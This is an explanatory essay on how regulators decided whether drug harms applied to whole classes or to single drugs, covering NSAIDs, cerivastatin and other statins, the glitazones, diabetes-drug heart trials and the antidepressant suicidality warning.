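The advisory committees had voted 17 to 13, with two abstentions, to keep valdecoxib on the market, and the rheumatologists among them wanted to leave the choice to doctors and patients, but the FDA overruled them. In the same memorandum, the officials dismissed spontaneous reports as evidence about heart attacks but relied on them for skin reactions. This was reasonable because severe blistering reactions are very rare without a drug.

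The problem with lumiracoxib was liver damage. The drug never reached the US market, but Australia withdrew it in August 2007 after eight reports of serious liver reactions, including two deaths and two liver transplants. European regulators removed it later that year but left celecoxib and etoricoxib on sale, and the liver damage did not prove to be a general feature of coxibs. Genetic research later linked it to particular variants of immune-system genes, which fits an idiosyncratic reaction. Lumiracoxib is also chemically closer to diclofenac, which occasionally injures the liver, than to celecoxib. There would therefore have been more reason to extend a liver warning to drugs of similar structure than to the other coxibs.

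### The meta-analysis of 2013

The FDA had asked makers of the older NSAIDs to search their own trials for signs of heart risk. They submitted limited data that, by the agency's account, produced no new insights. For most of the class, the FDA never received the data that were supposed to test the presumption of a shared risk.

The best evidence came from academics. *Vascular and upper gastrointestinal effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Coxib and traditional NSAID Trialists' Collaboration, 2013) pooled 280 trials of NSAIDs against placebo, with 124,513 participants, and 474 trials of one NSAID against another, with 229,296. Few long trials had compared an older drug with placebo, so the researchers estimated the older drugs' risks against placebo largely by the method Jenkins and Seligman had used, but with far more data. They combined the risk of coxibs against placebo with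 the risk of coxibs against the older drug.

Coxibs raised the rate of major vascular events (heart attack, stroke or death from vascular disease) by 37%, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 66%. Diclofenac raised it by 41% (12% to 78%). Coxibs and diclofenac each caused about three extra events a year per 1,000 patients, one of them fatal. The estimate for high-dose ibuprofen was similar, at 44%, but its interval ran from an 11% fall to a 133% rise. Ibuprofen did clearly increase the combined rate of heart attacks and coronary deaths. Naproxen showed no increase in major vascular events, with a rate ratio of 0.93 (0.69 to 1.27).

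So the warning on all NSAIDs was justified for diclofenac, which doctors had prescribed for decades without noticing the danger, and probably for high-dose ibuprofen too. Patients who had switched from celecoxib to diclofenac to protect their hearts had probably gained nothing. The European agency changed its position in 2013 and applied the coxib precautions to diclofenac, and in 2015 it added warnings for high-dose ibuprofen. The meta-analysis added little about most of the other 14 drugs.

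The FDA took the results to its advisory committees in February 2014. One of its reviewers, Andrew Mosholder, had concluded that naproxen did not share the risk of celecoxib and ibuprofen. The Hospitalist (2015) reports that the committees voted 16 to 9 that the data did not show a substantially lower risk for naproxen.

In July 2015 the FDA strengthened the warning. The old labels said that NSAIDs might cause heart attacks and strokes, and an agency spokesman told NBC News that the new ones would say they do (HealthDay, 2015). RheumNow's *FDA Strengthens MI and CVA Risks Associated with NSAIDs* (2015) reports that the changes also told doctors that the danger can begin in the first weeks of use and appears greater at higher doses. The FDA also retreated from the idea that the risk was similar for every NSAID, saying that newer information made this less clear but that the evidence was too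 weak to rank any one above or below another.

### PRECISION and its critics

The FDA had let Pfizer keep selling celecoxib on condition that the company run a long trial comparing it with older NSAIDs. The trial, PRECISION, began in 2006 and took ten years. Investigators randomly assigned 24,081 arthritis patients with heart disease or a raised risk of it to celecoxib, naproxen or ibuprofen (Nissen, 2016). They aimed to show that celecoxib was not much worse than naproxen, which required a hazard ratio of 1.12 or less and an upper confidence limit below 1.33.

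Celecoxib easily met the trial's criteria for noninferiority. Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death occurred in 2.3% of patients on celecoxib, 2.5% on naproxen and 2.7% on ibuprofen. The hazard ratio for celecoxib was 0.93 against naproxen (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.13) and 0.85 against ibuprofen (0.70 to 1.04). Celecoxib also caused fewer serious stomach and bowel events than either of the other drugs, even though every patient received a drug to protect the stomach.

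Critics objected first to the doses. Nine in ten patients had osteoarthritis, and the rules for that disease let their doctors raise the dose of ibuprofen or naproxen but not of celecoxib. The average dose of celecoxib was 209 mg a day, about half the lower dose in APC. A Professor Jones, quoted by the limbic, pointed out that if all three drugs become riskier at higher doses, this design favours celecoxib. The objection is strong if the question is whether blocking COX-2 alone is dangerous, but it matters much less to someone with osteoarthritis, who would normally take about the trial dose of celecoxib.

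A bigger problem is that 68.8% of patients stopped taking their assigned drug and 27.4% dropped out of follow-up. When patients stop taking their assigned drugs, the groups' risks become more alike, which makes it easier to conclude that one drug is no worse than another. An analysis limited to the time on treatment and the following 30 days gave similar hazard ratios, which lessens the concern, but people who stay on a drug may differ from those who stop.

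FitzGerald also argued, Patient Care Online reports, that most of the patients were at low risk. Three quarters of them had no established heart disease. In an editorial he raised the problem of aspirin, which nearly half the patients were taking at the start. Ibuprofen and naproxen can interfere with aspirin's effect on platelets, which may have led to some of the events in those groups. The trial used a low dose of celecoxib and had no placebo group, so it did not disprove FitzGerald's hypothesis, although the cardiologist Milton Packer claimed that the evidence had destroyed it.

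The lack of a placebo group also limits what can be learned from PRECISION about the class warning. The similar event rates are compatible with all three drugs raising the risk by the same amount or with none of them raising it. The trial does provide some evidence against singling out celecoxib at ordinary doses as the dangerous drug in the class.

### Was naproxen over-warned?

The 2005 label probably overstated naproxen's risk by suggesting that all NSAIDs might be similarly risky. The meta-analysis's best estimate is that naproxen causes no extra heart attacks or strokes. But the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 27%, so naproxen has not met the standard that exempted aspirin from the warning. In the PRECISION trial, it did no better than low-dose celecoxib. Keeping some warning on naproxen was defensible, but the evidence for treating it like diclofenac was already doubtful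 in 2005 and was poor by 2013.

If regulators had exempted naproxen from the warning, doctors would presumably have moved patients to it, but naproxen is hard on the stomach. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Nonsteroidal Anti‐Inflammatory Drugs and Risk of Gastrointestinal Bleeding*, puts the odds of bleeding on naproxen at 4.31 times the odds without an NSAID, compared with 2.28 times for ibuprofen and 1.16 times for celecoxib. The increase for celecoxib was not statistically significant. Naproxen may be the best choice for a patient with a bad heart and a healthy stomach, and celecoxib for one with a history of ulcers. The main drawback of a uniform warning is that it does not help either patient choose.

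Other recent work has not clearly ranked NSAIDs by their risk to the heart. *Overall compilation of adverse effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, a 2025 study of a national patient cohort, linked only celecoxib to strokes and related disease, but did not show that it was worse than the other NSAIDs.

Zingler and Herdegen (2026) challenge the whole warning in *In Patients Experiencing Pain and Inflammation, the Use of Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*. They argue that people who need NSAIDs already have a raised heart risk because inflammation damages blood vessels, and that taking the drugs is mostly a sign of this risk rather than its cause. Zingler's listed affiliation is MSD, the name Merck uses outside North America.

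Their argument is a fair criticism of the observational studies. One analysis they cite found 34% more heart attacks among users of rofecoxib, 38% more with diclofenac and 6% more with naproxen, and the first two figures could be partly due to sicker patients taking those drugs. That cannot explain the results of APPROVe or APC, which randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo.

Zingler and Herdegen reply that those trials enrolled people at risk of polyps, and that the 2013 meta-analysis found no significant increase among patients with arthritis. But the placebo trials in that analysis lasted less than seven months per participant on average, even with the three-year polyp trials included, so most of the arthritis trials must have been shorter. They could easily have missed a one-third increase in risk. NSAIDs may still be safer for people with inflamed joints than for others.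 A long placebo-controlled trial in arthritis patients would settle the question, but few patients in pain would stay on a placebo for three years.

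## Cerivastatin and rosiglitazone: two drugs judged apart from their classes

The FDA treated the heart risk of NSAIDs as common to the whole group because it could not reliably tell the drugs apart. By contrast, regulators concluded that cerivastatin, a statin, and rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, were each more dangerous than their relatives, which stayed on sale without the same restrictions. Later evidence has confirmed that judgement for cerivastatin, but it is still uncertain whether rosiglitazone is more dangerous than its relatives.

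### Deaths from muscle breakdown

Bayer withdrew cerivastatin (Baycol) from the US market on 8 August 2001, after patients died of rhabdomyolysis, a rapid breakdown of muscle that can cause kidney failure. Five other statins were on sale at the time. In 2002 FDA scientists led by Judy Staffa compared the six drugs by dividing the rhabdomyolysis deaths reported to the agency by the number of each drug's prescriptions. *Potential for Conflict of Interest* (2004), by Psaty, Furberg and colleagues, gives the figures.

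| Statin | Prescriptions (millions) | Reported deaths | Deaths per million prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| cerivastatin | 9.8 | 31 | 3.16 |
| lovastatin | 99.2 | 19 | 0.19 |
| simvastatin | 116.1 | 14 | 0.12 |
| atorvastatin | 140.4 | 6 | 0.04 |
| pravastatin | 81.4 | 3 | 0.04 |
| fluvastatin | 37.4 | 0 | 0 |

Cerivastatin accounted for 2% of the prescriptions and 42% of the deaths. Its rate was 36 times that of the other statins together (95% confidence interval 22 to 58). Spontaneous reports are usually a poor way to compare drugs, since doctors may report harms from one drug more readily than from another. Psaty and colleagues accept that such biases make ratios of up to 2 or 3 hard to interpret, but a ratio of 36 is too large for these biases to explain.

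In *Incidence of hospitalized rhabdomyolysis in patients treated with lipid-lowering drugs* (2004), Graham and colleagues used the insurance records of 252,460 patients. Among people taking atorvastatin, pravastatin or simvastatin alone, they found 0.44 hospital cases of rhabdomyolysis per 10,000 patient-years. The rate for cerivastatin alone was 5.34, about 12 times as high. When cerivastatin was taken with a fibrate, another kind of drug for lowering blood fats, the rate was 1,035, or roughly one patient in ten each year. These rates are imprecise because the study had only 24 cases, but even the lower confidence limit for the combination was 389.

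### Why this molecule was worse

Statins block HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme the liver uses to make cholesterol. Muscle cells have the same enzyme. The usual explanation of the muscle damage is that blocking the enzyme there deprives the cells of substances they need, although the details are unsettled. If that is right, the harm is on-target and should depend on how much active drug gets past the liver to the muscles.

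Cerivastatin was unusually potent, and about 60% of a swallowed dose reached the general circulation, compared with 5% or less for simvastatin and lovastatin. The liver takes up most of those two drugs before they reach the rest of the body, which is useful because the liver is where they are meant to act. A highly potent drug can be safe at a low enough dose, and Bayer started with 0.2 and 0.3 mg. But these doses lowered LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, by only 25% to 28%, about as much as the lowest dose of atorvastatin. To compete, Bayer obtained approval for 0.4 mg in 1999 and 0.8 mg in 2000.

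Bayer had little room to raise the dose of cerivastatin further. In July 1999, a company trial of 1.6 mg had found that about 12% of patients had severe rises in creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged muscle. Company scientists described an "exponential increase of side effects" between 0.8 and 1.6 mg. According to documents that emerged in litigation, a company committee decided not to publish the results.

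Gemfibrozil, a fibrate, could raise patients' exposure to cerivastatin well above what that dose would produce, without any change to their cerivastatin prescription. It interferes with CYP2C8, one of the two main enzymes that break cerivastatin down, and with a transporter that carries statins from the blood into the liver. In a crossover study, ten people took gemfibrozil or a placebo for three days and then a single 0.3 mg dose of cerivastatin. On average, gemfibrozil raised their exposure to the level expected from a 1.7 mg dose. That is more than the dose Bayer's scientists had thought unacceptable to study in a broad population.

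Fibrates also raise the risk of rhabdomyolysis with other statins. In the insurance records, adding a fibrate multiplied the rate by about 14 for the three other statins and by nearly 200 for cerivastatin, though both multiples are very uncertain. But the interaction explains only part of cerivastatin's excess risk. *Data Mining of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System* reports gemfibrozil use in 12 of the 31 deaths. The other 19 still amount to about two deaths per million prescriptions, roughly 20 times the rate for the other statins.

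Within about 100 days of cerivastatin's launch, Bayer had six US reports of severe muscle damage, and five of the patients had also taken gemfibrozil. If the drugs did not interact and 1.5% of cerivastatin users took both, the probability of this happening was about 1 in 220 million. Bayer did not tell doctors to avoid the combination until December 1999, more than 18 months later, and the proportion of cases involving it hardly changed afterwards.

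The label had meanwhile mentioned "rare cases" of rhabdomyolysis with cerivastatin "and other drugs in this class". That was true, but a class warning can hide the greater danger of one drug, and this one gave doctors no reason to think that cerivastatin was any worse than the other statins.

### A harm shared in very different amounts

Public Citizen treated cerivastatin's withdrawal as a reason to worry about every statin. Twelve days later, it petitioned the FDA for stronger muscle warnings on the remaining five, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Our Petition To Require New Warnings on the “Statin” Family* (2001). Its concern had some basis, since all statins can cause dose-dependent muscle damage, according to *Rhabdomyolysis or Severe Acute Hepatitis*. But the risk with the other statins is much lower than with cerivastatin, at about two or three cases of rhabdomyolysis per 100,000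 patient-years.

At that rate, an increase in rhabdomyolysis is hard to detect even in very large trials. In the long placebo-controlled trials of four statins that Psaty's team pooled, 8 of 33,683 patients on a statin had rhabdomyolysis, against 5 of 33,623 on placebo. The relative risk was 1.59 (confidence interval 0.52 to 4.86). This result does not establish that the drugs caused rhabdomyolysis, but it shows that none of the four carried a risk close to cerivastatin's.

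The SEARCH trial later provided evidence on how far the risk depends on dose. It followed 12,064 people taking either 80 mg or 20 mg of simvastatin a day for about seven years. Muscle disease developed in 52 patients on the higher dose and one on the lower. Rhabdomyolysis developed in 22 patients on the higher dose, or about 5 per 10,000 patient-years. This rate is close to the insurance-record estimate for cerivastatin alone, although the two studies defined cases differently. In June 2011 the FDA told doctors not to start anyone on 80 mg, but patients who had already taken it for at least a year without muscle problems could continue. The agency did not restrict lower doses of simvastatin.

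Rosuvastatin, a potent statin that reached the US market in 2003, looked to some critics like another cerivastatin. Public Citizen petitioned the FDA to withdraw it in March 2004. The FDA refused a year later because it found that rosuvastatin's muscle risk was similar to that of other statins. It did strengthen the dosing advice for patients likely to have high blood levels of the drug. Its manufacturer, AstraZeneca, had already abandoned an 80 mg dose after cases of muscle damage in trials, while Bayer had kept raising the dose of cerivastatin. The comparison was therefore unfair for rosuvastatin at the doses on sale.

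The remaining statins are hard to rank by muscle risk. *A Survey of the FDA's AERS Database* (2012) found that rosuvastatin had the most muscle reports relative to prescriptions, and that risk tended, roughly, to rise with potency. *The Association Between Statin Drugs and Rhabdomyolysis* (2025) found that a rhabdomyolysis report was much more likely with simvastatin than with rosuvastatin. Both used spontaneous reports, which tend to surge for a drug after bad publicity, so neither ranking deserves much trust. The far larger gap for cerivastatin is more credible because it also appeared in the insurance records.

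### Side effects that spread from label to label

Muscle damage was a real class effect, and regulators had good reason to put it on every statin label. The evidence for other additions was much weaker. In 2009 the UK regulator, the MHRA, completed a Europe-wide review and decided that sleep disturbance, memory loss, sexual dysfunction, depression and a rare lung inflammation were effects of the whole class. MHRA's *Statins* (2009) shows that some of the evidence for this was weak.

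Memory loss was about as common on statins as on placebo, except with rosuvastatin. The MHRA conceded that it could not assess causation for most of the drugs, but it could not rule out a link because some patients' symptoms had returned when they restarted treatment. The data supported adding depression to the labels of atorvastatin and rosuvastatin. The MHRA added it to the other statins' labels too, partly because a study had suggested a link between depression and low cholesterol. The lung warning was based on published case reports and on how dangerous the condition can be. In one large trial of simvastatin, three patients on the drug and twelve on placebo developed the condition.

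Pravastatin's label mentioned urinary problems, but the MHRA declined to add this one harm to the other statins' labels because the evidence was weak.

In February 2026 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, an academic group that holds patient-level data from the large statin trials, tested these label entries. Reith, Blackwell and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, listed 66 side effects from the labels of five statins, leaving out muscle problems and diabetes, which they had already confirmed. They then counted these effects in 19 double-blind trials, in which 123,940 participants took a statin or a placebo for a median of four and a half years. Blinding matters because patients who know they are taking a statin and have read the leaflet may blame the drug for poor sleep.

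Only four of the 66 were significantly more common on statins: two kinds of abnormal liver test, changes in the urine, and swelling. Of these, only the liver abnormalities increased with dose, which supports a causal link. Memory loss, depression, sleep disturbance and sexual dysfunction were not significantly more common, so the 2009 class warning now looks too broad in covering them. The trials had about an 80% chance of detecting even a 9% increase in a harm that affects 1% of people a year.

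Lung inflammation is harder to rule out as a side effect. If a harm affects one person in 100,000 a year, only about three cases would occur by chance in each half of the pooled trials, so the trials could miss a real but very rare reaction. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a meta-analysis on statin side effects*, epidemiologist Ian Douglas said that flawed claims have exaggerated both the harms and the benefits of statins.

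Reith and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 200,000 people in the UK stopped taking statins over six months in 2013 and 2014, after misleading claims that a fifth of users had side effects. That could cause between 2,000 and 6,000 avoidable heart attacks, strokes and similar events over a decade. Publicity rather than the labels was the main cause, but a label that lists harms the drug does not cause makes such claims easier to believe.

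### Troglitazone's liver damage

Glitazones, formally thiazolidinediones, treat type 2 diabetes by activating a protein called PPAR-gamma, which switches genes on and off in fat and other tissues. This makes the body respond better to its own insulin. Troglitazone was the first glitazone to reach the US market, in 1997. In its trials, 1.9% of patients taking it had liver enzymes more than three times the normal limit, compared with 0.6% on placebo, and reports of liver failure came soon after its launch. Its UK seller withdrew it within months, but American doctors could prescribe it until March 2000.

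By then two alternatives were available, rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, both approved in 1999. In trials of these drugs, about 0.2% to 0.3% of patients had the same rises in liver enzymes, a rate similar to that on placebo. Regulators still advised liver tests every two months during the first year of treatment as a precaution. They relaxed this advice after several years in which neither drug showed troglitazone's pattern of harm.

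Troglitazone's dose and structure also gave reasons to expect a difference. Patients took hundreds of milligrams of it, compared with 4 to 8 mg of rosiglitazone and 15 to 45 mg of pioglitazone. The body can also turn troglitazone's side chain, which resembles vitamin E, into reactive compounds. Liver damage therefore looked like an off-target effect of troglitazone alone, and the trials of the other two drugs directly supported leaving them on sale. The effects of rosiglitazone and pioglitazone on the heart were much harder to separate.

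### The case against rosiglitazone

In May 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis of 42 trials of rosiglitazone. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone than on placebo or other treatments (95% confidence interval 3% to 98% higher). The odds of death from cardiovascular causes were 64% higher, but the confidence interval ran from 2% lower to 174% higher.

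Only 158 of the 27,847 participants had a heart attack. The rate was slightly lower on rosiglitazone (86 of 15,565, or 0.55%) than in the comparison groups (72 of 12,282, or 0.59%), but these totals are misleading because the trials differed in their patients' risk and in the proportion who received rosiglitazone. Nissen and Wolski rightly compared the groups within each trial before combining the results. But with so few heart attacks, the choice of method made a large difference to the result.

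If one of the trials had one heart attack among 400 patients on rosiglitazone and none among 200 controls, its odds ratio would be infinite. A common remedy is to add half an event to each cell of the table, which brings the ratio down to about 1.5. Nissen and Wolski used Peto's method, which excludes trials with no events at all because they contain no information about the ratio. Critics wanted to include those trials by using corrections of this kind. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant under several alternative corrections, which it calls arguably more appropriate. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, also warn that results based on sparse events can change substantially with reasonable changes in method.

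Even a larger set of trials left rosiglitazone's cardiovascular risk hard to judge. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* (2026) examines 54 trials that the FDA considered in 2010. In 15 of them, nobody had a major cardiovascular event, and in another 21, all the events were in one group. In two thirds of the trials, patients in the control group dropped out more often than those on rosiglitazone. People who leave early have less time to have a recorded heart attack, so the difference in dropout could make rosiglitazone look worse than it is.

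The critics showed that the finding was fragile but did not show that it was wrong. Another 2007 meta-analysis, of four longer trials with 14,291 participants, found 42% more heart attacks on rosiglitazone (6% to 93%). It also found that the drug doubled the risk of heart failure but had no apparent effect on cardiovascular deaths, according to the review *Thiazolidinediones*.

### Two warnings for one drug, one for the other

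In August 2007 the FDA put a boxed warning about heart failure on both rosiglitazone and pioglitazone. In November it added a warning about heart attacks and angina to rosiglitazone alone, noting that the evidence was inconclusive.

It was easier to decide that heart failure was a class effect. Activating PPAR-gamma makes the kidneys retain salt and water, and a weak heart may be unable to pump the extra fluid. The same action controls blood sugar, so rosiglitazone and pioglitazone should both cause heart failure, and trials of each had found that they did.

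The case for separating pioglitazone from rosiglitazone on heart attacks came mainly from PROactive, a trial that randomly assigned 5,238 patients with diabetes and diseased arteries to pioglitazone or placebo. After about three years, its main outcome, which included operations on leg arteries, was 10% less frequent on pioglitazone, a difference that chance could explain. Heart attacks, strokes and deaths together, a secondary outcome, were 16% less frequent (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%). This was weak evidence that pioglitazone protects the heart, but much better evidence that it does not cause a large increase in heart attacks. Pioglitazone also affects blood fats more favourably than rosiglitazone does, which might explain a difference in risk between the two drugs.

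Pioglitazone was therefore not given the heart attack warning, just as aspirin had not been given the NSAID warning, because each drug had a suitable trial of its own. Rosiglitazone's trial, RECORD, was still under way. European regulators had asked for it in 2000, and it randomly assigned 4,447 patients either to add rosiglitazone to their treatment or to take two older drugs, metformin and a sulfonylurea.

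RECORD's final results, from 2009, were reassuring overall but not about heart attacks. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives a hazard ratio of 0.99 for cardiovascular death or hospital admission for cardiovascular disease (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16). The hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63), so the true effect could have been anything from a 20% reduction to a 63% increase. Heart failure was about twice as common on rosiglitazone. The trial was also unblinded, and an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, reported in 2010 that trial staff had handled some cases in ways that favoured the drug.

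The same year David Graham of the FDA, who had also led the study of rhabdomyolysis, compared the two glitazones directly in the records of 227,571 Medicare patients aged 65 or over. Compared with pioglitazone, rosiglitazone had statistically significant hazard ratios of 1.27 for stroke, 1.25 for heart failure and 1.14 for death. The ratio for heart attacks was 1.06 (0.96 to 1.18), which was not significant. The drugs therefore differed clearly in heart failure, although their warnings about it were the same, but not in heart attacks, for which only rosiglitazone carried a warning. Some fatal heart attacks outside hospital may have been recorded only as deaths, which would hide part of any difference. Doctors might also have given the drugs to different kinds of patients, especially after the publicity of 2007.

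### Europe suspends, America restricts

On 23 September 2010, the European Medicines Agency and the FDA announced different decisions on rosiglitazone from largely the same evidence. The European agency recommended suspending the drug. European regulators had already barred it for many patients with heart disease, and the agency could not think of a further restriction that would make its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA limited it to patients already taking it and to those who could not control their blood sugar with other drugs and had decided, with their doctors, against pioglitazone. Of the 33 members of the FDA's advisory panel, 12 had voted for withdrawal, and the others had divided between restrictions, stronger warnings and no change.

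The European decision is easier to defend if pioglitazone was a good substitute, because patients then lost little when rosiglitazone left the market. But France suspended pioglitazone in 2011 because of a possible link with bladder cancer. The American approach kept rosiglitazone available as an alternative and allowed for the possibility that the heart attack warning was wrong. The FDA also ordered an independent re-examination of RECORD, but it halted TIDE, the trial designed to compare the two glitazones directly, because it doubted that exposing more patients to rosiglitazone was ethical.

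Specialists at Duke University reassessed the deaths, heart attacks and strokes recorded in the RECORD trial. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that they confirmed the original findings. The hazard ratio for heart attacks was almost unchanged at 1.13. The reassessment addressed the suspicion that RECORD's staff had misjudged cases, but the trial had too few heart attacks to give a precise answer. In November 2013 the FDA announced that it would lift the prescribing restrictions, and in 2015 it ended the remaining safety programme, but rosiglitazone did not return to Europe.

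In *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, Wallach and colleagues (2020) analysed the individual records of more than 21,000 trial patients, which Nissen and Wolski did not have. Rosiglitazone raised the odds of a combined outcome of heart attack, heart failure or death by 33% (95% confidence interval 9% to 61%). Heart failure rose by 54% and accounted for much of the increase. The odds ratio for heart attacks was 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51), and it fell to 1.09 when the researchers added trials for which they had only summaries. The evidence had become stronger for heart failure, the harm rosiglitazone shared with its class, but the evidence for heart attacks, the harm that set it apart, was weaker than it had seemed in 2007.

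### A heart test for every new diabetes drug

The FDA had meanwhile extended the concern about rosiglitazone to all new drugs for type 2 diabetes. In December 2008 it published guidance asking the maker of each one to show that it does not cause "an unacceptable increase in cardiovascular risk", even if the drug had no chemical or biological connection to the glitazones. FDA guidance is formally only a recommendation, but a company that ignored this one risked having its drug refused.

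The guidance set two limits for the risk ratio of major cardiovascular events between patients on the new drug and a control group. If the upper end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval was 1.8 or more, the company needed more data before approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug, but the company had to run a trial afterwards to show that the upper end was below 1.3. If it was already below 1.3, the company generally didn't need to run a further trial.

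The two stages were a compromise between speed and certainty. By the standard formula, a company whose drug has no effect on the heart needs about 90 events for an 80% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8, but about 460 to rule out 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, that means 4,500 patient-years of follow-up before approval and 23,000 in total. A drug could pass without being harmless. With 1,000 events, a drug with a ratio of 1.12 would have an interval of about 0.99 to 1.27, below the limit of 1.3.

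Rosiglitazone, the drug that prompted this test, would have failed it on Nissen and Wolski's estimate for heart attacks, which had an upper confidence limit of 1.98. It would have passed on RECORD's combined result for cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes, for which the Duke team calculated a ratio of 0.95 with an upper limit of 1.17.

By 2020, none of the trials run under the guidance had found the kind of increased risk they were designed to detect, according to Mezher (2020), in *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*. The biggest surprise was the substantial and consistent reduction in heart and kidney disease with SGLT2 inhibitors, which remove sugar through the urine, and with GLP-1 drugs, as described in the American College of Cardiology's *2020 FDA Guidance for Diabetes Drug Development* (2021). Doctors now prescribe both partly for those benefits.

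The trials did find a different harm. Saxagliptin, from a class called DPP-4 inhibitors, had no effect on its trial's main measure, the combined rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, but it raised hospital admissions for heart failure by 27%. Among other drugs in the class, a trial of alogliptin gave weaker evidence of an increase, and a trial of sitagliptin found none. In 2016 the FDA put heart failure warnings on saxagliptin and alogliptin. The required trials had given the agency separate data on each drug, so it did not have to guess whether the whole class shared the risk.

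Heart trials were expensive, and they sometimes delayed patients' access to new drugs. In February 2013 the FDA declined to approve insulin degludec, a long-acting insulin, until it had data from a dedicated heart trial. It approved the drug in September 2015 on interim results, and the completed trial found no excess risk. Companies may also have abandoned some candidate drugs because they could not afford such trials, but it is impossible to count how many.

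The FDA reconsidered the policy in October 2018. By then companies had completed outcome trials of eight drugs, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Panel Will Reckon With Need For Diabetes Drug CV Risk* (2018). The agency's advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement, but in March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a replacement. In the new draft, the FDA no longer asks every company to "uniformly rule out a specific degree of risk", as quoted in AJMC's *FDA Issues New Draft Guidance on T2D Medication Safety Trials*. It asks instead for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug before approval and for enough older patients and patients with kidney or heart disease.

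This is a limited check for heart attacks. If 1% of patients a year have a major cardiovascular event, 4,000 patient-years on the drug and as many in a control group produce about 80 events. That is nearly enough to rule out a risk ratio of 1.8 but far too few to rule out 1.3. However, the broader requirement is more likely to reveal harms outside the heart, which the 2008 guidance had left largely to chance.

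The 2008 policy has so far been wrong as a prediction that other diabetes drugs would cause heart attacks. But it required evidence instead of placing a warning on untested drugs, so its errors were easier to correct. Trials could clear each drug individually, and they produced knowledge that a precautionary warning would not have.

### Why only one of the two disputes ended

The case against cerivastatin was settled quickly because the drug greatly increased the risk of a harm that was rare in people not taking it. Thirty-one deaths were enough to distinguish it from other statins. Researchers could also demonstrate part of the mechanism in ten people over three days. Doctors had no good reason to keep prescribing cerivastatin because they could offer five other statins, several with proven benefits for the heart.

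The disputed harm of rosiglitazone was a modest increase in heart attacks, which are already common in people with diabetes. If the true ratio is 1.17, the best estimate from the patient-level data, a trial would need about 1,270 heart attacks to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and the RECORD trial had 120. Once regulators had restricted the drug and doctors had largely stopped using it, nobody was likely to pay for a trial of that size.

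## Antidepressants and the suicidality warning

Regulators could confidently single out cerivastatin because it was so much worse than the other statins. When the FDA asked in 2003 whether antidepressants make some children suicidal, it had trials of nine drugs but could hardly distinguish their risks. It eventually put a boxed warning on every antidepressant, including old ones for which it had seen no trials in children. It did so partly because any antidepressant without the warning would look safer, and doctors might switch to it.

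### Paroxetine and two regulators

Companies ran the trials because Congress had offered them extra months of market exclusivity for testing their drugs in children. A company earned the extra months whether or not its drug worked. By January 2003 the FDA had approved only one antidepressant for depressed children, fluoxetine (Prozac). Fluoxetine and paroxetine (Paxil) are both selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), which raise the level of the brain chemical serotonin.

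In the paroxetine trials, FDA reviewers noticed that children on the drug had more events coded as "emotional lability" than children on placebo. The code covered many kinds of behaviour, including suicide attempts. The agency asked the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, to re-examine the data (FDA 2004, testimony to Congress). The company searched the electronic records of six placebo-controlled trials for strings such as "overdose", "suic" and "hung". Staff who did not know which treatment each child had received then picked out the events that might be suicidal. In May 2003 the company reported more of these events on paroxetine than on placebo. The difference was clearest in one of the three depression trials.

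The UK regulator, the MHRA, responded by contraindicating paroxetine for depression in patients under 18. On 19 June, the FDA recommended that doctors not use it for depressed children, but said its review was unfinished. In August, the maker of venlafaxine (Effexor), an antidepressant that acts on serotonin and a second brain chemical, added a note about suicidality and hostility to the drug's label. The MHRA contraindicated that drug too, while the FDA considered the data preliminary and took no action.

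In December 2003 the MHRA extended the contraindication to all SSRIs except fluoxetine. It exempted fluoxetine because it judged this the only SSRI whose benefits in depressed children clearly outweighed its risks. The exemption did not require fluoxetine to be free of the harm. The MHRA deliberately steered doctors towards the drug with the best evidence that it worked.

FDA officials were reluctant to copy the British rule because they understood that British specialists could still prescribe a contraindicated antidepressant in some circumstances, whereas an American label would make no exceptions. Fluoxetine fails in 30% to 40% of cases, and doctors usually then tried one of the drugs the MHRA had ruled out.

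### What counts as a suicide attempt

In July 2003 the FDA asked the makers of eight other antidepressants to search their trials as GlaxoSmithKline had done. The companies interpreted the request differently. Some counted almost every event they found as a suicide attempt, including those of a girl who had slapped herself in the face and children who had swallowed a few pills in front of their parents. At least one company let the people who classified its cases see which treatment each patient had received. For another drug, a strong signal in the FDA's own rough analysis became weak after the company reanalysed the data.

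The FDA then sent descriptions of all the events to Columbia University, where a panel of experts on suicide in young people classified them without knowing who had taken a drug and who a placebo. Blinding mattered because many cases were ambiguous. A reviewer who suspects the drug may call a shallow cut a suicide attempt if the child was taking it and an accident if the child was on placebo. With so few events in each trial, a few such judgements could create or hide a difference between drug and placebo. FDA staff could not classify the events themselves because many had already seen which treatment each child received.

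The reclassification took until July 2004, and one FDA reviewer, Andrew Mosholder, thought it unnecessary. He had concluded by early 2004 that the existing data showed a link. His superiors disagreed and did not let him present that conclusion at a public meeting in February, though they did show the data behind it. They feared that a premature announcement would lead patients to stop a drug that was helping them. The Columbia classification ended up supporting Mosholder's conclusion, though waiting for it made the conclusion more credible to the outside experts who had to vote on it.

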